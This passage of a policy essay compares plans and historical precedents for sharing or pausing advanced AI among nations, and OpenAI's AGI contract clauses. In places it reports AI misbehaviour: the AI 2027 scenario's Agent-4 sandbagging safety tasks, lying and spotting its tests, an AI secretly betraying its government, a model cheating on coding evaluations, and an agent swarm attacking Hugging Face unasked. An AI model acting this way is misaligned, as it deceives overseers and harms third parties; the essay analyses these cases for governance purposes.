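Amodei's 2026 condition is the fairest to applicants, because it depends on what they do rather than on how far ahead the United States is. It would work better as a trigger if he said who would judge whether a country had met the standards. If members had to agree unanimously, any one of them could keep an applicant out.

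### Whether a leader would still share

The case for waiting is that a country far ahead can be generous, giving away medicines and AI services without fearing that the recipients will overtake it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues make the related argument that a longer American lead over China would give the United States more leverage in negotiations. But more leverage could let the United States get what it wants while conceding less.

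Both arguments can be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI is worth 100 to the United States, and a rival has a 30 per cent chance of destroying half of that value through sabotage. The expected loss is 15, so the United States would gain from any settlement that prevented the sabotage and required it to give up less than 15. If a longer lead cut the rival's chance to 4 per cent, the expected loss would be 2, and self-interest would justify giving up no more than that.

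If the same lead also made AI worth 1,000, the expected loss would be 4 per cent of 500, or 20. The rival's maximum share would have fallen from 15 per cent to 2 per cent, but it could receive more in absolute terms than before. This is possible because total benefits can grow, whereas votes always add up to 100 per cent, so the leader can share them only by giving up some of its own control. A long lead therefore makes it easier for the leader to be generous with benefits but gives it no similar reason to share ownership.

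The Marshall Plan is good evidence that a dominant country can be generous with money. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States, by far the richest country in the world, gave Western Europe about $13 billion. But it was partly trying to limit the influence of a rival, the Soviet Union, and the recipients gained no vote over American policy.

Aschenbrenner's account of what a lead can do also makes his guarantee of non-interference hard to believe. He compares superintelligence to the American-led coalition's 20- to 30-year technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. He expects that a country with superintelligence could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. China would then have no way to punish the United States for breaking its word. It might accept the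 deal because it had no alternative, but it would have good reason to resist for as long as it could.

Other critics think the attempt to gain a lead is itself the danger. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another and provoke an arms race that neither wanted. The democracies may never gain the clear advantage that both plans require if their attempt to win makes China speed up.

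### What became of the Quebec Agreement

Britain was on both sides of such a bargain over the atomic bomb. In 1941 its scientists were ahead in studying how to make one, and when Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, the British government responded coolly. By July 1942 the Americans were overtaking them, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and recommended a merger. By then the Americans were less interested, and early in 1943 they restricted the exchange of information.

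Churchill and Roosevelt repaired the partnership at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed that their countries would not use the bomb against each other, and would not use it against anyone else or tell others about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain should fairly receive after the war.

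The United States kept to the rule on consent during the war. British representatives gave their approval in July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima. But the United States did not keep the promise Bostrom cites, to continue full co-operation after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill had repeated that promise in a memorandum they signed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944. Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not find his copy, which someone had apparently filed with naval papers. Truman signed a new statement in favour of co-operation in November 1945, but five months later he told Churchill's successor, Clement Attlee, that it did not oblige the United States to help Britain build atomic plants.

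The McMahon Act, which cut Britain off in August 1946, also contained a trigger. It barred Americans from exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective and enforceable international safeguards against destructive uses existed. Congress never made that declaration. Britain now faced much the same condition that the Baruch Plan had set for everyone.

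Few members of Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement when they voted on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such law if he had seen the agreement. Aschenbrenner describes the agreement as a secret pact and presents it as a model without mentioning this history. In a footnote, he suggests that Congress should know about an AGI project and that the Senate should confirm its key officials. That would help, though it falls short of a ratified treaty.

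Britain had one bargaining asset left, a claim on uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the United States have the ore for two years and gave up its right of consent over the bomb's use, in return for information in a few fields. Britain had already decided to build its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and tested hydrogen bombs in 1957. Full co-operation resumed only in 1958, after Congress amended the law.

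So Britain regained its place largely by showing that it could manage alone. Its scientists had learned a great deal at Los Alamos, and researchers from allied countries could similarly learn from an American AGI project. But they would need enormous numbers of chips to use what they knew. As long as the project needed their factories, Japan and South Korea would be in a stronger position than Britain was.

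### Atoms for Peace and access that can end

Atoms for Peace, the precedent for the outer circle, has a better record. It began in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to supply nuclear material for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries received reactors, fuel and training in exchange for promises of peaceful use, and most of them never built a bomb. Situational Awareness treats this as the only approach shown to work.

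Some plans draw on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace offer, but he made it four years after the first Soviet atomic test, when the United States had lost its monopoly and was competing for other countries' goodwill. The offer is therefore poor evidence of how a country would behave with a decisive lead.

The recipients gained no say over American weapons, and the suppliers could not fully control what they had supplied. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water.

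A supplier can withdraw access to AI much more easily than it can take back a reactor. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had taken it offline by Friday. The Commerce Department had sent the company a private letter restricting access from other countries and by foreign nationals in the United States, apparently because of concern about jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. A country in Aschenbrenner's outer circle could lose its benefits just as quickly, even if it had broken no promise.

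### The forecasts and the events of 2025 and 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some of the causes he predicted have appeared. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The accusation concerned distillation, or training one model on another's output, which is less serious than the theft of model weights that Aschenbrenner feared.

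The US government has become more involved in AI development without taking it over. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to train AI on federal scientific data using the national laboratories' computers. The order compares the programme to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the programme is meant to speed up scientific research and does not merge the AI companies.

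On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and includes no foreign government. Five days later Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). This choice fits Aschenbrenner's forecast that national security officials would become involved.

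His other predictions have not come true so far. The companies have not merged, their researchers have not moved to a secure site, and no alliance of democracies is developing superintelligence together. The supply-chain declaration with nine partner countries is the closest thing to his inner circle, but it covers materials and equipment rather than the models. He gave the project until 2028 to begin, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But the events of 2026 suggest that a government can exercise considerable control, as the Commerce Department did in June, without building anything that allies could join.

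### Amodei's call to slow down

In 2024 Amodei wanted the democracies to build powerful AI quickly, but by September 2026 he wanted them to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

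He proposed three steps:

- Every frontier company would admit independent evaluators, as Anthropic has committed itself to doing.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' support.
- The democracies would try to co-ordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Amodei described four levels of co-ordination with China for the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

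The main change is that Amodei now says the three steps need not happen strictly in order. In the 2024 plan, adversaries come to terms last, after they have given up competing. Now the United States could reach an agreement with China while both were still building AI. In 2024 he wanted the lead as a means of winning support for the coalition, and he now also wants it to provide time for safety work.

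Amodei has kept the rest of the strategy. He still wants to deny China advanced chips, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Neither essay's three-step plan includes shared ownership. The agreements he has in mind would limit what each country builds without making China or any other country a partner in building AI.

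A columnist in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The columnist cites a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. On this view, Amodei should put more effort into sharing evidence of danger with Beijing.

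ChinaTalk argues that slowing down may reduce the United States' lead by less than people assume. Suppose Chinese companies gain about six months by learning from American models. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. This reasoning applies to delays in release, but limits on computing power or on automated research would probably use up some, but not all, of the lead.

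In his November essay, Amodei admits to a similar tension in Anthropic's strategy. A leading company can do more to raise industry safety standards, but it also speeds up the field by being ahead. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race for superintelligence encourages others to race, and that a company in second place could still set a good example.

The American and Chinese governments both responded badly to the September essay. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Amodei of fearmongering. If Beijing sees even a proposal for joint limits as an attempt to contain it, it is unlikely to give up its own AI projects in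 return for benefits. The two governments did agree in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that commits China to far less than giving up its projects would.

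## Plans that wait for proof of safety or a rival's agreement

Some writers tie the next stage to evidence that a model is safe, or to a deal with China, because the United States could be ahead of China and still not know whether it could trust its own AI. They disagree about which should come first, much as the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed in 1946 over whether inspection should come before disarmament.

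### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence. In one of its two endings, called "slowdown", the United States centralises development, gathers evidence that a model is aligned (that it has the goals its developers intended), and only then makes a deal with China.

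The turning point comes in October 2027, when OpenBrain relies heavily on a model called Agent-4. Staff have noticed that Agent-4 does better at some safety tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. After someone leaks their concerns to the press, the US government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down, even though a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

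Researchers then question isolated copies of Agent-4, which can no longer coordinate their answers, and catch them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a less capable replacement whose reasoning people can read. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

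| Date in the story | Question | Who decides | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Should OpenBrain slow down? | Oversight Committee, 6–4 | Circumstantial signs of sabotage, and public pressure |
| November 2027 | Should the other US projects close? | The President, after talks with the companies | Fear of losing the lead to DeepCent |
| January to April 2028 | Are the new models aligned? | OpenBrain's researchers | Readable reasoning at first, later safety arguments written mostly by AIs |
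| June 2028 | Is China's model aligned? | The Chinese government | Tests that older Chinese models build and run |
| July 2028 | Should the two countries sign a treaty? | Both governments | Advice from the AIs that negotiated it |

No outside body judges any of these steps. In June 2028 American diplomats tell China that its model is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. China refuses but agrees to run tests that the American AI has designed. The Chinese model passes, but the Americans suggest it sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall.

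In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, evidence of alignment does not lead the United States to share anything either. In December 2027 diplomats consider merging American and Chinese research into one international project, and the scenario mentions an "Intelsat for AGI", but neither government wants to look as if it is giving in. By February 2028 OpenBrain has a more trustworthy model and a growing lead, and the President decides to try to win outright.

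In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the American and Chinese AIs negotiate the deal, and the Chinese one secretly betrays its own government. Both countries agree to replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, whose first duty is to enforce the treaty. They replace them at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out, a safeguard the Baruch Plan lacked. If each side converted a tenth of its chips at a time, a government that stopped early would be ahead by about a tenth at most.

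Other countries get no vote at any stage. European leaders demand a pause in 2027, after learning that the United States had shown its allies only obsolete models. Around 2030, countries join a world government that is called the United Nations, but the United States obviously controls it.

Kokotajlo and colleagues state that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a forecast, not a recommendation, and that it makes optimistic technical assumptions. The scenario's short summary labels this ending a "committee takeover" because the superintelligence answers to the Oversight Committee.

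### The plan they do recommend

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published its own plan in *AI 2040*. Under this "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Plan A puts the deal with China before the proof of safety. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say the two governments make a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a cautious decade solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the whole process reversible. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a writer who contributed to both scenarios, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin".

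The governments would regulate AI together without jointly owning a project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the team wants a deal between all the major powers, under which several companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms-control deal that would let each country take the time it needed without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Other countries would have no national project to join, so there would be no decision about when to admit them.

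A reader who commented on the announcement doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of AI companies. If American leaders believed superintelligence was dangerous enough to need such a deal, the reader argued, they would not leave it to companies. They might still do so under strict government control, which is how private firms run nuclear power stations. But political pressure for a takeover could be strong, and a government that took over its AI companies would end up with the kind of national project that Plan A avoids.

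### The MIRI draft: a halt before anything else

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI staff members Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would agree to stop first. Nobody would build superintelligence until it was safe, which might take decades.

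They do not trust governments to pause later, because no one can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China might last a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which Forethought's draft would require permission. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone could own up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, without supervision. At peak rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

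The treaty would also restrict research on AI algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which is below the level anyone would monitor.

#### Six stages without triggers

In Appendix C, Scher and colleagues describe one path to the treaty and beyond it, which they present as hypothetical and not as a recommendation:

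| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundations | The United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin sharing information |
| 2. Communication | They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on important systems every year, and give notice of large training runs |
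| 3. Limits | They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways of checking what chips are doing |
| 4. Treaty | The limits take effect |
| 5. Preparation | Countries work on alignment and on problems such as misuse, economic disruption and concentrated power |
| 6. Superintelligence | Countries put the solutions into practice and build it |

Appendix C sets no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more demanding steps as political will grows. That is a realistic view of diplomacy, but without dates or tests, neither government could accuse the other of breaking a promise if the process stopped at the second stage.

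#### How states join

States that accept the treaty would form a coalition, which Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join. Members would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out could not have large numbers of AI chips and might face sanctions. If there were credible evidence that a non-member was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage that state's data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them.

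An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus, so joining the coalition would not give a country a vote on them. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later include other states with significant power or with leverage over AI development, but they leave its membership to negotiation.

Changing the governance structure requires the Council's consensus, so either founder could apparently keep a third country off the Council. Each new member would also have a veto, which would make every later decision harder to reach. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, it would pass 81 per cent of the time with two members, but only 35 per cent of the time with ten.

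#### Who could lift the restrictions

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending the halt but leave the details open:

- alignment researchers have a record, over years, of solving the problems they work on;
- experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
- a globally monitored project is ready to proceed with due caution.

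World leaders could add other conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The Executive Council can amend the treaty, so it would in effect decide whether the conditions had been met, and either Washington or Beijing could keep the restrictions in place. All other members could recommend changes at a review conference every three years, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

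If the Council never declared the conditions met, the halt would continue, because the treaty has unlimited duration and no fallback date. That makes sense if the danger is declaring AI safe too early, but it would frustrate a country that thought the conditions had been met years ago.

Members of this treaty would share control over a halt, but not ownership of an AGI project. Companies could keep their chips as long as they housed large clusters in monitored facilities, and a government would gain no right to use a model that another country had trained. The "globally monitored" project in the list of conditions might or might not have shared owners, because monitoring requires only access for inspectors.

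#### Weak points

Surprise inspections would need the Council's approval, and the Council makes proactive decisions by consensus. So an American or Chinese delegate could apparently block an inspection of a site in their own country, which would bring back part of the 1946 veto problem. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own verification, with full access to the coalition's data.

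The treaty may also have become harder to apply since 2025, when its drafters thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They wanted AI development to stop before AI could automate much of AI research. They warned that if a model could already do that, limits on training would not be enough, and governments would need more invasive controls on running models. By August 2026, Anthropic's Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

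Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its technological lead under the treaty, which may be the largest obstacle. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its AI chip clusters. Nobody could easily force the United States or China to do this, though Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that each could use on the other's chips.

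### Who could certify safety inside a national project

The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* arises from a contract between the government and OpenBrain, and at least half of its members may be technology executives. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a firmer arrangement. She asks how to make a centralised AGI project less dangerous if the United States pursues one, but takes no position on whether it should.

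She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, especially training a new model or expanding what a system may do. A project director who ignored the board would be breaking the law.

The separate risk-monitoring team would give the board estimates, but the engineers who work directly with the models would see the danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse would require these engineers to report at regular intervals, and also whenever the project's effective compute grew by a set factor or a model showed an ability on an agreed list. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework set the factor at two, Anthropic's at four and Google DeepMind's at six. A 64-fold increase in effective compute would therefore trigger six reports under OpenAI's factor, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's.

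Engineers who disagreed with their managers could use a dissent channel, through a representative who kept their names secret. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She would also require engineers to report an ability at a level well below the one at which the project must stop.

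This board could declare a safety trigger met, and it would know far more than an outside panel. But it would still be an American institution, and Congress could change its powers. Allies would have reason to trust a finding that a model was unsafe, since the board would be acting against the project's interest. They might be more doubtful if the board found year after year that the model was not yet safe enough to share, because that finding would also preserve American control. The law that created the board could address this by giving allied scientists seats on it or access to its files.

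### What demonstrated alignment would require

Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project to present an affirmative safety case at each formal checkpoint before moving to the next stage. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. "Affirmative" means that the burden of proof is on the developer, so a lack of known problems is not sufficient.

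A safety case first needs a clear claim to prove. In *AI 2027*, Safer-1, the replacement for Agent-4, still has the wrong goals, but OpenBrain can control it because people can read its reasoning and would notice any substantial plotting. The next model, Safer-2, can be controlled and has the right goals. A promise to admit allies once the project had "a safe model" might take effect with Safer-1 in late 2027 or with Safer-2 in January 2028, depending on whether the drafter meant "safe" to require only control or the right goals as well.

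Ordinary tests give less assurance than they seem to. Suppose experts think a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model passes a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and a misaligned one passes 10 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. But if a misaligned model can recognise the test and behave well during it, it may also pass 90 per cent of the time, in which case the chance stays at 50 per cent after a pass.

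The fictional Agent-4 recognises its tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. METR had trouble testing GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on real coding tasks, and this shows that a capable model can defeat the purpose of a test in practice too.

Researchers can partly get around this problem by looking at how a model reaches its answers. Many current models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they respond. In the story, OpenBrain makes its new models reason in English and avoids training them to make that reasoning look good. If training rewarded innocent-looking thoughts, a model might learn to hide its intentions, and its written reasoning would stop being useful evidence.

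Because its reasoning is transparent, Safer-1 speeds up AI research only about twentyfold, while Agent-4 could speed it up seventyfold. A project in a close race would be tempted to go back to reasoning that people cannot read, and OpenBrain does so with Safer-3. From then on the researchers depend on Safer-2 to check Safer-3, and on Safer-3 to help design Safer-4. By April 2028 the AIs have written most of the safety case and tests, and the researchers disagree about whether to believe them. An early mistake could carry through to every later model.

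Scher and colleagues want much stronger evidence of alignment. They doubt that early AGIs could solve alignment quickly, or that people could be confident in controlling the AGIs while they worked on it. Their draft asks for a record built up over years and for agreement among experts, whereas OpenBrain takes about three months to go from shutting down Agent-4 to a model it considers aligned. Two plans with the same condition, "once alignment has been demonstrated", could therefore differ by decades in when they treat it as met.

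Even a sound safety case covers only one system and one use. Allies who became co-owners because Safer-2 had passed would still be co-owners when the project trained Safer-3. A trigger based on a single certificate therefore determines when they join, but the project would need a new safety case for each later model. A drafter could let the new owners vote on those later cases, so that they help judge safety as well as benefit from it.

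### The US-China dialogue of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risk, though on a much smaller scale than any of these plans requires. On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced both a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the State Council said in November.

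The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". He wrote that Xi seemed to like "super intelligence" too. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The label therefore does not mean the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence itself.

Neither side committed to slowing down. The statements provide for an exchange of views and a communication channel, but they set no limits on training and require no inspections. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House gave no starting date for the channel, and that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

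Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should be told quickly about a threat to nuclear command systems.

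By 11 November the arrangement had not advanced much in public. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the two countries were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. If the exchange led to similar tests, each government could more easily judge the evidence in the other's safety cases. But the two countries could share test methods without letting each other run the tests on their models, and the fictional summit of June 2028 breaks down over that access.

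The channel resembles one item in Appendix C's second stage, and the dialogue could grow into the information-sharing in the first stage. The two governments have not announced the other main steps in those stages, such as a ban on first use of AI-driven cyberattacks against infrastructure or advance notice of large training runs. The dialogue is therefore not the rival's agreement that Plan A or the MIRI draft depends on, and it would not meet a condition such as "once China has accepted limits on training".

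It may not develop into one soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most that current relations allow. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. On that view, neither country has much reason to accept limits, because the United States would give up its lead and China its chance to catch up.

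The channel could still help both governments prepare for a later agreement. Triolo said that they would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country warns the other. The domestic reports would give officials records of what had gone wrong with advanced models. For a verified slowdown, each government would also have to let the other check that these records were complete.

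## OpenAI's charter and contract clauses on AGI

OpenAI has signed a text that gives a declaration of AGI legal effect, but no government is known to have done so. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to help a competitor that comes close to AGI, and its 2019 contract with Microsoft excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use. Neither text provides for admitting countries, and the contract would have taken rights away from a partner rather than granted them. They are still useful evidence because companies with billions of dollars at stake had to interpret a written AGI trigger and then renegotiate it.

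### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical condition might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

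The charter does not specify who applies this test, so presumably OpenAI would. It would have to judge a competitor's values and chances of success, often without seeing the competitor's internal results, and it would give up its own position if it decided that the competitor met the test. A case-by-case agreement could appoint someone else to judge, but only after OpenAI had decided that an agreement was worth negotiating.

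Even with a number attached, the condition requires judgement. If three forecasters gave a project a 45, 50 and 60 per cent chance, only the third would think that OpenAI had to stop competing. The outcome could not show who was right, since a project with a 45 per cent chance succeeds nearly half the time. The suggested test also ignores OpenAI's own prospects. If OpenAI had a 70 per cent chance and the competitor 60, the competitor would meet the test, although the charter's commitment is about a project that gets close "before we do".

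OpenAI has since moved away from the promise without formally withdrawing it. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) described the clause as being about helping other organisations to advance safety instead of racing with them, and did not mention the two-year test. OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 left the promise out, and Euronews (2026) took this to mean that the company would no longer step aside. But the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause on 24 June 2026.

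Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written on his blog earlier that April that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and proposed sharing the technology broadly so that nobody held the ring. That aim is hard to reconcile with the charter clause under which OpenAI would use its staff and computers to help whichever safe project was ahead.

At least one writer has argued that the condition already holds. According to the summary in Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, the writer considers Anthropic the kind of safety-focused project the charter describes and wants OpenAI to give up the race in its favour. But safety culture is only half of the condition. The company could reply that Anthropic is not closer to AGI than OpenAI is, and the charter gives nobody else the authority to overrule that answer.

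### What Microsoft stood to lose

In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and supplied computing infrastructure in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Its definition of AGI, quoted in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), uses almost the same words as the one in OpenAI's charter.

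OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* quotes OpenAI as saying that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. On that wording, Microsoft would have kept its rights to earlier models.

Other accounts of the consequence differ. The Information wrote that Microsoft had access through 2030 and that the only risk was that the board would cut it off. One of its sources, cited in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, said that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. OpenAI's description is better evidence of what the board could do, though it was a website summary and not the contract.

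The provision gave OpenAI a sweeping right, but Microsoft's executives had few reservations about it in 2019, according to The Information, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. A country that wants a promise of later membership might also find it easiest to get while the leading state thinks the trigger is remote, but the leading state may then try to renegotiate as the trigger approaches, as Microsoft did.

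### A threshold in dollars

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies added a second condition, "sufficient AGI". The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, reports that Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Microsoft's maximum was then $92 billion. An earlier report put the total for OpenAI's first investors, including Microsoft, at about $100 billion.

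The AI only had to be capable of generating $100 billion, so the board could have made its decision based on a forecast. Many readers thought instead that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had earned the money, which could have taken a very long time because the company did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

Whether a system met the threshold would have depended heavily on the method used to estimate its earnings. If the board expected a system to earn $12 billion a year, it would miss a $100 billion threshold over five years, when it would earn $60 billion, but pass over ten, when it would earn $120 billion. The board would also have had to make assumptions about prices and competitors. Microsoft could not declare AGI or forbid a declaration, but it had some control over the evidence because it had the right to approve the method.

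The public evidence for the figure is stronger than the evidence for its use in the clause. *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court in May 2026, contained a target return of $92 billion. The account of how the figure worked as a test of AGI still rests on The Information's reporting.

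### The dispute of 2025

By 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its for-profit arm so that it could eventually sell shares to the public, but Microsoft withheld the consent it needed. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and its rights to OpenAI's technology extended past 2030, while OpenAI wanted to keep the clause and reduce the 20 per cent share of revenue it paid to Microsoft.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that AGI was near. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as hype, The Decoder reports, and proposed a different test, 10 per cent annual growth in the world economy. OpenAI's board could hardly have met that test just by declaring it met, and official statistics would have confirmed it only afterwards. The companies also discussed replacing AGI with artificial superintelligence in the contract, which would have postponed the trigger.

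Microsoft feared that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). This fear affected the negotiations even without a declaration, because as long as OpenAI alone could decide, Microsoft could not be sure how long its rights would last and had reason to make concessions in return for certainty. OpenAI, meanwhile, stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it did not complete the restructuring by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

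### A panel and two dates

OpenAI and Microsoft reached an agreement on 28 October 2025. Microsoft approved OpenAI's restructuring and received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion. OpenAI gave up its sole power to declare AGI, and an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration it made.

The terms that OpenAI (2025) published treat Microsoft's rights in three ways:

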